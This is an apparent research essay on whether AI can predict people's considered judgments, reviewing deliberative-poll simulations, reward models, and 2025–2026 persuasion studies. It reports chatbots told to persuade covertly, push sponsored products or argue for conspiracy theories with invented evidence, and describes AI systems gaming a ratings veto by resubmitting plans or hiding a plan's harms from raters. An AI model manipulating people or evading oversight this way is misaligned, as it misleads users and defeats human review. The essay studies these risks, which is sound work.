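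Longer persona descriptions didn't help either. With no persona, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the survey results on average. Four demographic attributes reduced the gap to 30 points, and a full life story left it at 31. Many details in the life stories probably had little to do with the policies. A record of what someone had said about energy or the environment might be more useful than more details about their family.

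Both studies also mostly ran the models without extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 and the six models in the Korean experiment had it switched off. Wali and Tayyab tried step-by-step reasoning with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which corrected its reversals on individual questions, but its average change was still more than five times the human figure. This is some evidence that reasoning alone isn't enough, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind the best models of late 2026.

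### Whether the considered opinions were harder to predict

Wali and Tayyab conclude that language models can predict what groups believe but not how those beliefs shift. Their own figures cast doubt on the first half of this conclusion. Before deliberating, people rated the statement that the other side believes some things that aren't true 7.67 on average, while GPT-5.1's personas rated it 4.47.

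Predicting a change in opinion is also a different task from predicting the opinion that results. An AI that aims at reflective judgments needs to predict the final opinion, by whatever method. The next table uses the item-by-item figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini to compare their errors before and after deliberation. It gives the average distance, in points, between the models' mean answers and people's on the five statements about the other party.

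| | Error before deliberation | Error after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 | 1.43 |

GPT-5.1 was closer to people's considered opinions than to their first ones, even though it usually moved in the wrong direction. On the statement about false beliefs, for example, its answer started far too low and rose while people's fell, so the gap narrowed. Gemini moved in the right direction on most of the hostile statements but often went too far, and its final answers were worse than its first.

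In the Korean results, the method was also about equally bad at predicting the panel's first opinions and its considered ones. Averaged over the six models, the error was 17.0 percentage points before the simulated citizens received any information, 17.7 after they had debated, and 15.3 after the monologues.

When support for the reactors differed by more than five points between two groups of real respondents in the first survey, the models put the groups in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, even though their estimates for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average. The committee didn't release individual records from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues couldn't check whether the models would order groups equally well after deliberation.

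These findings are a good reason not to replace a deliberative poll with personas prompted in this way. They don't show that considered opinions are harder for models to predict in general than first opinions. Because the method already fails on first opinions, we can't use it to measure any extra difficulty that reflection adds.

### Forecasting the change or training on it

A model could predict what a panel will decide without acting as each citizen. Developers could give it the first survey, the briefing and the programme, and ask what percentage of the panel will support a proposal at the end. Neither 2026 study tested this kind of forecast.

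*Change My View?* (2026) has a model read an online post and a reply, then directly rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster is to change their opinion. A rating of k is converted to a probability of (k − 1)/9, so a 7 becomes about 67%. The paper compares the model's mean squared error with the error from always predicting the average rate of change.

As in the 2018 experiment, a constant forecast can be hard to beat. If 30% of posters change their minds, always saying 30% gives an error of

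0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

A model with an error above 0.21 would be less useful than the constant, even if its reasons sounded plausible. In the study by Chen, Chen and Li, models instead played the role of the poster and did only slightly better than chance.

Developers can also train a model on real changes of opinion. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four. Each person privately gave an opinion on a six-point scale, talked to each of the other three for four minutes, and gave a second private opinion. The researchers then gave each model a participant's demographic details, starting opinion and reasons for it, and had the model play that person.

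Without further training, the small model Llama-3.1-8B simulated people who agreed too readily. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.34 in the simulations but only 0.10 among real people. After the researchers trained the model on what people in other groups had written, the fall was 0.06. One real participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout. In the untrained model's simulation, this participant claimed to have changed their mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained model's simulation stayed close to their real view.

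Training also helped on topics the model hadn't seen before, and it helped two other small models. The exaggerated willingness to agree therefore looks at least partly correctable. The trained models still made errors predicting individual changes.

Chuang and colleagues also report that models with smaller errors on single opinions had smaller errors on changes. This might suggest that the ability to predict considered judgments arrives together with the ability to predict ordinary ones, but for private opinions the result is built into the measurements. Write a for the person's starting opinion, which the model already has, b for the final opinion and b′ for the model's prediction of it. The error in the predicted change is

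(b′ − a) − (b − a) = b′ − b,

which is also the error in the predicted final opinion. A fairer test would make models predict the starting opinion too.

These conversations also gave participants much less information and time than a deliberative poll does. Participants had no briefing and no experts, and the whole session took less than half an hour. Topics ranged from euthanasia to whether the planets influence personality, so some people may have needed facts that nobody in their group could supply.

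The public records from America in One Room would allow a better test. Developers could train a model on people's answers before and after deliberation for some proposals, then use it to predict the changes on others. The test should include proposals on which opinions moved sharply. Predicting no change would have worked well for the reactors, but it would have missed the 41-point fall in Democratic support for the savings bond.

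## Whether talking with an AI changes views as deliberation does

Developers could run a deliberative poll with real citizens but have each person talk the issue over with an AI instead of a group. This would cost far less than a weekend in Dallas, and people's opinions afterwards could serve as labels for their reflective judgments. An AI might even skip the conversation and predict what someone would say after hearing its arguments. With either method, developers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether a person's view changed because the AI supplied a fact they lacked, as the statute does for the deposit rater, or because it argued well for whichever side it took.

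### Ordinary conversations compared with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed judging an AI's influence by whether it moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest concerned taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The researchers then had 4,088 people in the United States rate the proposals on one topic, talk to one of six models and rate the proposals again. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone, only not to reveal which model they were. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel instead.

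The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views. Proposals that gained support after these conversations tended to have gained support in the polls too. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association, so merely using a chatbot probably doesn't explain the result. However, the control group was a third the size of the other group, so an association would have been harder to detect there.

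Average opinions moved in similar directions in the polls and after the AI conversations, but the spread of opinions did not. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the polls it had fallen by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. The evidence that the conversations widened the spread is weak, because the increase didn't differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07).

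Averages can hide such a difference. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. After a deliberative poll, their ratings become 4, 5, 7 and 8. If they talk to an AI instead, their ratings become 2, 5, 8 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, but the ratings end up closer together after the poll and further apart after talking to the AI.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that someone chatting alone never has to answer a person who disagrees. People with different values might disagree more once they understand a proposal, so a wider spread isn't necessarily a fault.

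Participants' ratings of the chatbots also poorly predicted how much the chatbots changed their views. Participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most qualities, such as how compelling and enjoyable it was, but it changed their views about as much as the others.

Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, for two reasons. First, similar shifts in opinion can have very different causes. A model trained on the 65 results could learn how far opinion on each proposal should move and push people that far with whatever arguments worked, getting a perfect score without helping anyone deliberate. Second, an AI might sometimes do better than a poll, for example by supplying a fact that the organisers left out, and training would penalise the improvement. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that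 benefit the company that made the model.

### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied models that did have instructions to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

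One of their methods closely resembles the second shortcut. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The table compares this method with two other changes. The first two rows are for openly available Llama models.

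| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Using the reward model raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The gain averaged only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. The 0.26-point gain from imitating persuasive conversations could easily be due to chance.

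Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence changed people's opinions more than telling it to use stories or appeal to their moral values. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased the change in opinion by less than half a point.

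The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A system that selects replies for their effect on belief can therefore become less accurate even if no reply is selected for being false.

This is a problem for anyone who defines a reflective judgment as what a person would say after hearing the AI out. Yudkowsky's item 20 concerned a search through options for the highest predicted rating. Here the AI searches through arguments, and the rater's final opinion depends on which one it selects. The AI could predict that opinion correctly because it chose the argument that would produce that opinion.

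### Standing by a view after learning how it came about

An obvious safeguard is to tell people how the AI influenced them and ask again. The best evidence that this removes misleading influence while keeping accurate influence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, arguments in favour raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In a later experiment, corrections did not reduce the effect of arguments against the theories.

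It works less well when there is no false claim to retract. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to push those books. Fewer than a quarter of the chatbot group noticed any steering.

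Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Most of those who had kept a book therefore stood by a choice that the chatbot had steered. If other books had been randomly selected as sponsored, many of these participants would presumably have stood by those instead. Their decision shows that they found the book acceptable, which may be enough when choosing a book, but not that they would have chosen it without the steering.

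Disclosure can also make people reject something true. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the tenant that his landlord has thirty days. He might dismiss the answer after learning that a law firm looking for clients runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a large effect of this general kind among 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a label identifying it as an AI. When people also saw its instructions, including one to hide its goal, the shift was 6.3 points.

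The chatbot and its instructions were identical in every group. Some people who saw the instructions may have ignored good arguments, while others may have sensibly checked weak ones, and the average doesn't distinguish between these responses. The notice also came before the conversation, so the experiment measured resistance to persuasion, not whether people gave up a view they already held.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a good outcome partly by whether a person's preferences at the end of a process support what happened along the way. But by then the process has already changed the person. For example, an altruist who reads Carlsmith's novel and becomes an egoist would pass this test.

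### Views that last and views that survive argument

Part of an opinion shift can last for months even when its source is an AI instructed to persuade, though one might expect a considered opinion to last longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of people who included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable.

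The effects of deliberation don't reliably last longer. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up the participants in America in One Room (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined answers to 26 highly polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On the economy, the average rose from 4.26 to 4.79 over the weekend of deliberation, but was back down to 4.34 ten months later. On immigration, it fell from 4.34 to 3.17, then rose to 4.01.

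By these averages, about 15% of the weekend's effect on economic opinions remained, compared with about 14% of the AI's effect in the persuasion experiment. The two studies used different questions and measures, and the deliberation figure isn't adjusted for changes in the control group. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

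Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't discredit the opinions people held on the Sunday afternoon. Participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign and their usual news, and they had forgotten some of what they heard. That is a reasonable defence of the poll as advice to government, but a test of durability would still reject many of the judgments that deliberative polls are designed to collect.

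A quicker test is to present people with the best case against their view, but the result depends heavily on who makes that case. In the 2026 persuasion contest, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. A person who would keep their view after talking to a champion debater could therefore change it after talking to a chatbot.

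One participant in the conspiracy experiments was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After the correction, it fell to 10%. Each conversation changed the participant's view, although the initial doubt was much closer to the truth than the near-certainty that replaced it.

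Part of the AI's advantage comes from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of words.

Asking people to defend their view themselves reveals even less. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) surveyed Swedish voters during an election, secretly switched some of their answers to the opposite political side, and asked them to explain the altered answers. Voters detected no more than 22% of the switches. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) ran a similar experiment in Argentina, where the switches didn't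 change voting intentions as they had in Sweden. But people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, so their confidence may carry some information that their stated reasons lack.

### True claims that mislead

Requiring accurate information seems the least controversial safeguard, and it helps. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, its conversations in favour of conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. In 14.8% of the conversations with the instruction, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead.

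The instruction didn't eliminate the effect, even though only 5.9% of the claims were clearly false. A model can mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Someone arguing that a moon landing was staged could leave a listener worse informed by truthfully saying that the flag seems to ripple, without mentioning the rod that held it out.

The requirement can also rule out changes that improve people's views. In the first experiment, 11.8% of the claims *against* the theories were clearly false, but those conversations still moved people 12.1 points towards a view that was nearly always true. A person who later learned of the errors might well discard the bad evidence and keep the conclusion.

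People can't apply this safeguard themselves during a conversation. In the 2026 persuasion contest, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied, so somebody else would have to check the claims. Checking wouldn't settle anything for the theme-park visitor, because both of his friends are telling the truth.

### Whether the result depends on which side the AI took

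*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. On this account, telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. An experiment can test one possible cause, the side the AI argues for, by assigning that side at random.

In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed an AI to argue for the theories with some people and against them with others. Average belief started at about 55 and ended near 69 if the AI argued in favour and near 43 if it argued against. The AI's instructions alone caused this gap of about 26 points, so anyone who used these answers as considered judgments would mostly have recorded which instructions the AI had. After the correction, average belief in the group whose AI had argued in favour fell to about 49, which reduced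 the gap to about 6 points.

If people reach similar views whichever side they hear first, the AI's initial choice of side can't have determined those views. The correction could still have moved everyone towards its own conclusion, so a stricter experiment would also vary who speaks last and what they argue. For the theme-park visitor, whose verdict depends on which friend speaks first, the difference might never disappear. Developers could then avoid training a model on either answer as if it were the only one. Deliberative polls could check for the same effect by varying the order of their briefing material, as the South Korean reactor poll did.

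## Whether predicting reflective judgment comes later than predicting ratings

The ordering claim is about predicting ratings. If developers need predictions of reflective judgments instead, the claim has to hold for that ability. AI could learn to predict ratings before it becomes dangerous but learn to predict reflective judgments only afterward. By late 2026, models predict many ordinary ratings nearly as well as a second person would. They may learn to predict reflective judgments just as early when more thought mainly uncovers facts, but there is little sign of this when people have to weigh values.

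### How well models predict ratings

Reward models have improved quickly. On the PPE Preference benchmark, a model predicts which of two answers a person chose, so guessing is right half the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports scores between 59% and 64% for earlier open reward models and 67.7% for GPT-4o. The best new model scored 79.8%, although it was much smaller than several of the models it beat.

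*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1%, compared with about 25% for guessing. But Malik and colleagues mostly defined the good answer as the correct one, because they considered people's preferences too subjective. The score is therefore better evidence that a model can find the answer a rater would approve after checking than that it can predict her first rating. They also found that a high score doesn't guarantee good training results, which can be much worse if the reward model and the system it trains come from different model families.

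Other studies compare a model's verdicts directly with people's. In *MKA* (2026), people and an AI grader decided whether work on professional tasks met stated criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), they decided whether a chatbot's reply broke a particular rule. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. The table also includes the experts who compared work products in their own fields.

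| Source | What people judged | Model agrees with people | People agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether work met a stated criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply broke a stated rule | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *GDPval* | Which work product was better | 66% | 71% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer was much better | 72.8% | 73.9% |

The 73.9% in the last row is people's agreement with their own choices from three days earlier, and it comes from only ten people. The other rows show agreement between different people. Both models and people do best where the question is most definite.

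A capable model can't necessarily predict what people will approve of. In the study of personal information, an AI judge without special training predicted only 59.6% of people's strong preferences, and it chose the personalized answers much more often than people did. The 72.8% came from a model trained on other participants' choices. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, in which leading language models overestimated how much users liked their conversations and a model trained on users' feedback predicted their satisfaction more reliably.

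Some measures of agreement also make the models look more accurate than they are. *EuroExec* (2026) examined an AI judge whose scores correlated with people's scores more strongly than people's scores correlated with one another. The judge had exaggerated the difference between the best and worst systems, which raised the correlation without making its scores more accurate. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three AI judges generally agreed with medical specialists about which system was best but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse, their average agreement with the specialists ranged from −0.20 to 0.47.

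### The limit set by people's inconsistency

Nothing can perfectly predict a person who gives different answers to the same question. But the rate at which people repeat their answers is not itself the limit. Suppose a person who compares two answers picks her usual favourite with probability q, independently each time. She makes the same choice on two occasions with probability

c = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2c − 1))/2.

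The ten people who returned after three days repeated 68% of their choices. If every choice was equally uncertain, they picked their favourite with probability q = 0.8, so a model that always named the favourite would be right 80% of the time. The limit is lower if people were certain about some pairs and indifferent about others. If 36% of choices were certain and the rest were coin flips, people would also repeat 68% of their choices, but no model could predict more than 68% of them. The best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

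The same reasoning applies when different people judge the same item. If experts agree with one another 71% of the time, a model that sees only the work can predict a randomly chosen expert's judgment with a maximum accuracy somewhere between 71% and 82%. The grading model's 66% accuracy is five points below a second expert's, but it might be as much as sixteen points below the maximum.

It also explains how a model can appear to agree with people more than they agree with one another. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports this result but cautions that it compared the model's verdicts with a majority vote, which is less noisy than one annotator's opinion. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in tax law fully agreed on only 3 of 20 statements, yet an AI grader's scores closely followed people's average scores. A group's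 average opinion can be much easier to predict than one member's opinion.

### Reasons to expect reflective prediction later

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of predicting considered judgments. Ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

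Part of this gap may be easy to close. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 got 69% right. More reasoning also raised its overall accuracy from 48% to 60%. A reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models couldn't, and extra reasoning only partly makes up for that. More importantly, Baig and colleagues didn't test how well models predicted the researchers' scores before discussion. Their result shows that models lag behind experts at predicting considered judgments, but it doesn't show that considered judgments are harder to predict than quick ones.

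One better reason to expect a delay is that considered labels are scarce. The main models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* learned from 26 million comparisons, whereas ten researchers' work on TASTE yielded 92. But adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve the Skywork reward model, while training on about 290,000 carefully checked ones produced a model that beat the best earlier open model. Most of that checking was automated, but checking by people improved the labels far more than checking by AI alone. A modest number of considered judgments might therefore help a lot.

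Predictions of reflective judgments are also hard to check. If a model predicts that the theme-park visitor will give his day an 8, developers can ask him that evening, but if it predicts what he would say after a month of thought, they have to wait for him to do that thinking, and most people never will.

Predicting reflective judgment is also difficult because a model needs to learn why people change their minds. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model choosing between two answers can pick the right one for a bad reason, and that training on the choice alone rewards it anyway. For example, a model might learn that the deposit rater lowers her score for a confident answer after studying it for an hour, but not that she does so because it gives the wrong deadline. The model would then mark down confident answers that are correct.

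Written reasons would help prevent this, but people have to write them. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons used for *EnGRICH* came with human critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a second model on those critiques to check the reward model's reasons on the remaining comparisons, and accuracy improved on all seven of their benchmarks. But in the critiques, people explained their ordinary choices, not why they later abandoned them. Given examples of researchers' preferences, the models in TASTE often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked. The simulated citizens in the deliberative-poll studies also failed to change their minds as real ones had, although many of their first opinions were wrong too.

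### Reasons to expect no delay

A model that reasons well can supply many of the facts people would discover for themselves. The researchers' discussions in TASTE suggest roughly how far this would go. In 17% of their disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful model could anticipate both corrections. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, which published facts might narrow but not necessarily resolve, and 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which published facts wouldn't settle.

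For factual questions, models may even be able to find the considered answer before they can predict the hasty one. An experimental version of the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, mostly by finding the correct answer among four, but only 79.8% at predicting which of two answers a person had chosen. The tests use different questions, and some of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 are deliberately off-topic, so the scores aren't cleanly comparable. But the model also scored 87.9% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests factual accuracy. A model could similarly find the thirty-day deadline in the statute without being able to predict how many hurried raters would miss it. Its answer would match the rater's reflective judgment if she read the statute while reflecting.

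Models already learn much about what people count as a mistake from ordinary text. This text also contains far more considered opinion than developers could pay for. For example, judges explain their rulings, and people write about why they left a religion or a career. But such text mostly records what people concluded and includes little about what they would have said at first.

Considered judgments might also be less noisy than ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. No model could reliably predict such ratings from the text. If reflection replaced them with settled opinions, the considered judgments would be easier to predict, even though they take more effort to reach.

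TASTE gives this argument some support. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. By the formula above, a model that saw only the proposals could have predicted at most about 62% of those first preferences. After discussion, when a researcher held a preference with strong confidence, other researchers agreed with it 68% of the time, so those preferences were more predictable than the first ones.

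Across all levels of confidence, agreement was slightly lower after discussion (49%) than before, so discussion alone didn't produce this improvement. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Developers can get more predictable judgments by keeping only the confident ones, but this leaves out questions people are still unsure about after reflection.

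### Expert judgment with and without a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI judgment where results show who was right. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. In each attempt, a model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate model, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

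The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models have also become better at predicting the results of experiments. On 1,173 experiments, the most accurate model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

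This is strong evidence that AI can supply facts that experts would need time to discover. When an experiment has a clear score, an expert who sees the result will usually accept it. Predicting her reflective judgment is then nearly the same task as finding the right answer, and a model can be trained to find the right answer without her feedback.

Having a score to aim at probably matters a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the tasks without telling two older models how the results would be scored or showing them any scores. Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantaged the models because the experts had kept their scores. But Opus 5 also did no better than chance in TASTE, where it had to predict which proposals researchers would prefer. Judging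 other people's plans is a different skill from designing experiments, so the missing score may not be the only reason for that result.

Questions about values have no score of this kind. A model could work out how long the theme-park visitor stood in line and what he will remember in ten years, but the visitor would still have to decide how much each of these matters. Training the model against a score would help only if somebody had already decided what a good weighting is. Rapid progress on TasteVal is therefore a good reason to expect models to predict considered judgments about facts early, but a much weaker reason to expect this for judgments about values.

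### Predicting a review committee

A commenter on an online forum argued more generally that AI will be able to predict considered judgments. A committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict what the committee would decide after a given amount of time. It could then use that decision as feedback without the committee meeting. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one that is part of how the AI makes decisions.

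The argument is convincing about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that the ability will arrive in time. Predicting several people's brains in physical detail through a week of discussion is probably much harder than many things that would make an AI dangerous. An AI would more likely use shortcuts, such as generalizing from what similar people tend to conclude, and the shortcuts tested so far have worked poorly for deliberation. A search through many proposals could also mislead a predicted committee, just as it could mislead the simulated copy of Hugh.

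Researchers who favour keeping people involved asked in reply how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Developers could check by convening a real committee for a random sample of proposals. If it reviewed 300 and reached the predicted verdict every time, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar proposals was below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This would take many meetings, but far fewer than convening the committee for every decision. However, developers would learn little about proposals unlike those in the sample, and these might include a powerful system's most dangerous ones. Prediction also wouldn't settle who should sit on the committee or how long it should think.

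### How close dangerous capabilities are

The time left for any of this depends on how soon AI can cause a catastrophe. The clearest warning sign in late 2026 is the automation of AI research, which could bring other dangerous abilities sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI agents already do a large amount of the research and development inside leading laboratories. They note that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. When they put the TasteVal trend into one forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks are small and easy to score, and none of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new idea. But if the forecast is even roughly right, good prediction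 of ordinary ratings will have arrived only a few years before superintelligence. That would make the ordering claim's "well before" doubtful even for ratings, and leave very little time for reflective prediction to catch up.

### Blocking plans and choosing them

How much this matters depends on what developers do with the predictions. The least demanding use is vetoing plans. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan and truthfully describes it as releasing an engineered virus in several cities. Almost anyone would reject it at once and still reject it on reflection, so predicting ordinary ratings is enough. For this use, the ordering claim only requires that AI can predict people's reactions to plainly described catastrophes before it can cause them, which is probably already true.

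People seem to agree more about harm than about quality. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined data in *Diffusion Reward Models* where several people had compared the same pair of answers. Everyone gave the same verdict on harmlessness in 87% of cases, but people took opposite sides on overall preference in 46% of cases. Some of the agreement on harmlessness may be trivial, because many pairs might have contained nothing harmful.

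Harm ratings can still be erratic. One person studied by Ghafouri and colleagues rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, but gave 0 to an equivalent request in different words. When people rated two requests with the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A model that predicted the average rating might therefore let some harmful requests through.

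A veto can reliably block catastrophic plans even when individual raters make many random errors. Suppose each rater misses a catastrophic plan 10% of the time, and any one of five raters can block it. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. However, a veto also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, the five together block 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% of them. Developers might accept this if a person can review blocked plans.

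The protection weakens if the system keeps revising its plans until one passes. After 100,000 independent attempts at a catastrophic plan, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. The veto then becomes another score the system searches against, as in Yudkowsky's item 20. The veto works best if a blocked plan stops the system or brings in a person instead of prompting another attempt.

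Adding raters doesn't help if the description leaves out the harm, because all five will make the same mistake. A hurried rater who heard only that leaded petrol makes engines run better would approve of it, but she would reject it if she also heard that it would damage children's brains for decades. She needs only the missing fact, not deeper reflection on her values. Developers therefore need AI that can uncover and honestly report a plan's hidden harms by the time AI can carry out such plans. Progress on tasks like TasteVal makes it more likely that AI will be able to uncover those harms in time. Getting AI to report them honestly is a separate problem, as in the case of the diamond and the hacked camera.

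Choosing the best plan is much harder because the predictions have to be accurate for the highest-rated options, where a search is most likely to find mistakes. Wang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when reward models picked the best of up to 32 answers to questions with known solutions. For some reward models, accuracy stopped improving or fell as the number of answers grew. When plans involve values, the developers also need predictions of what people would endorse on reflection, including about futures nobody has considered. The ordering claim would then require that AI can make those predictions reliably before it is powerful enough to act on them without correction. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 comes close to testing that, and in TASTE the best model still did worse than the researchers on ordinary proposals that a person can read in a few minutes.
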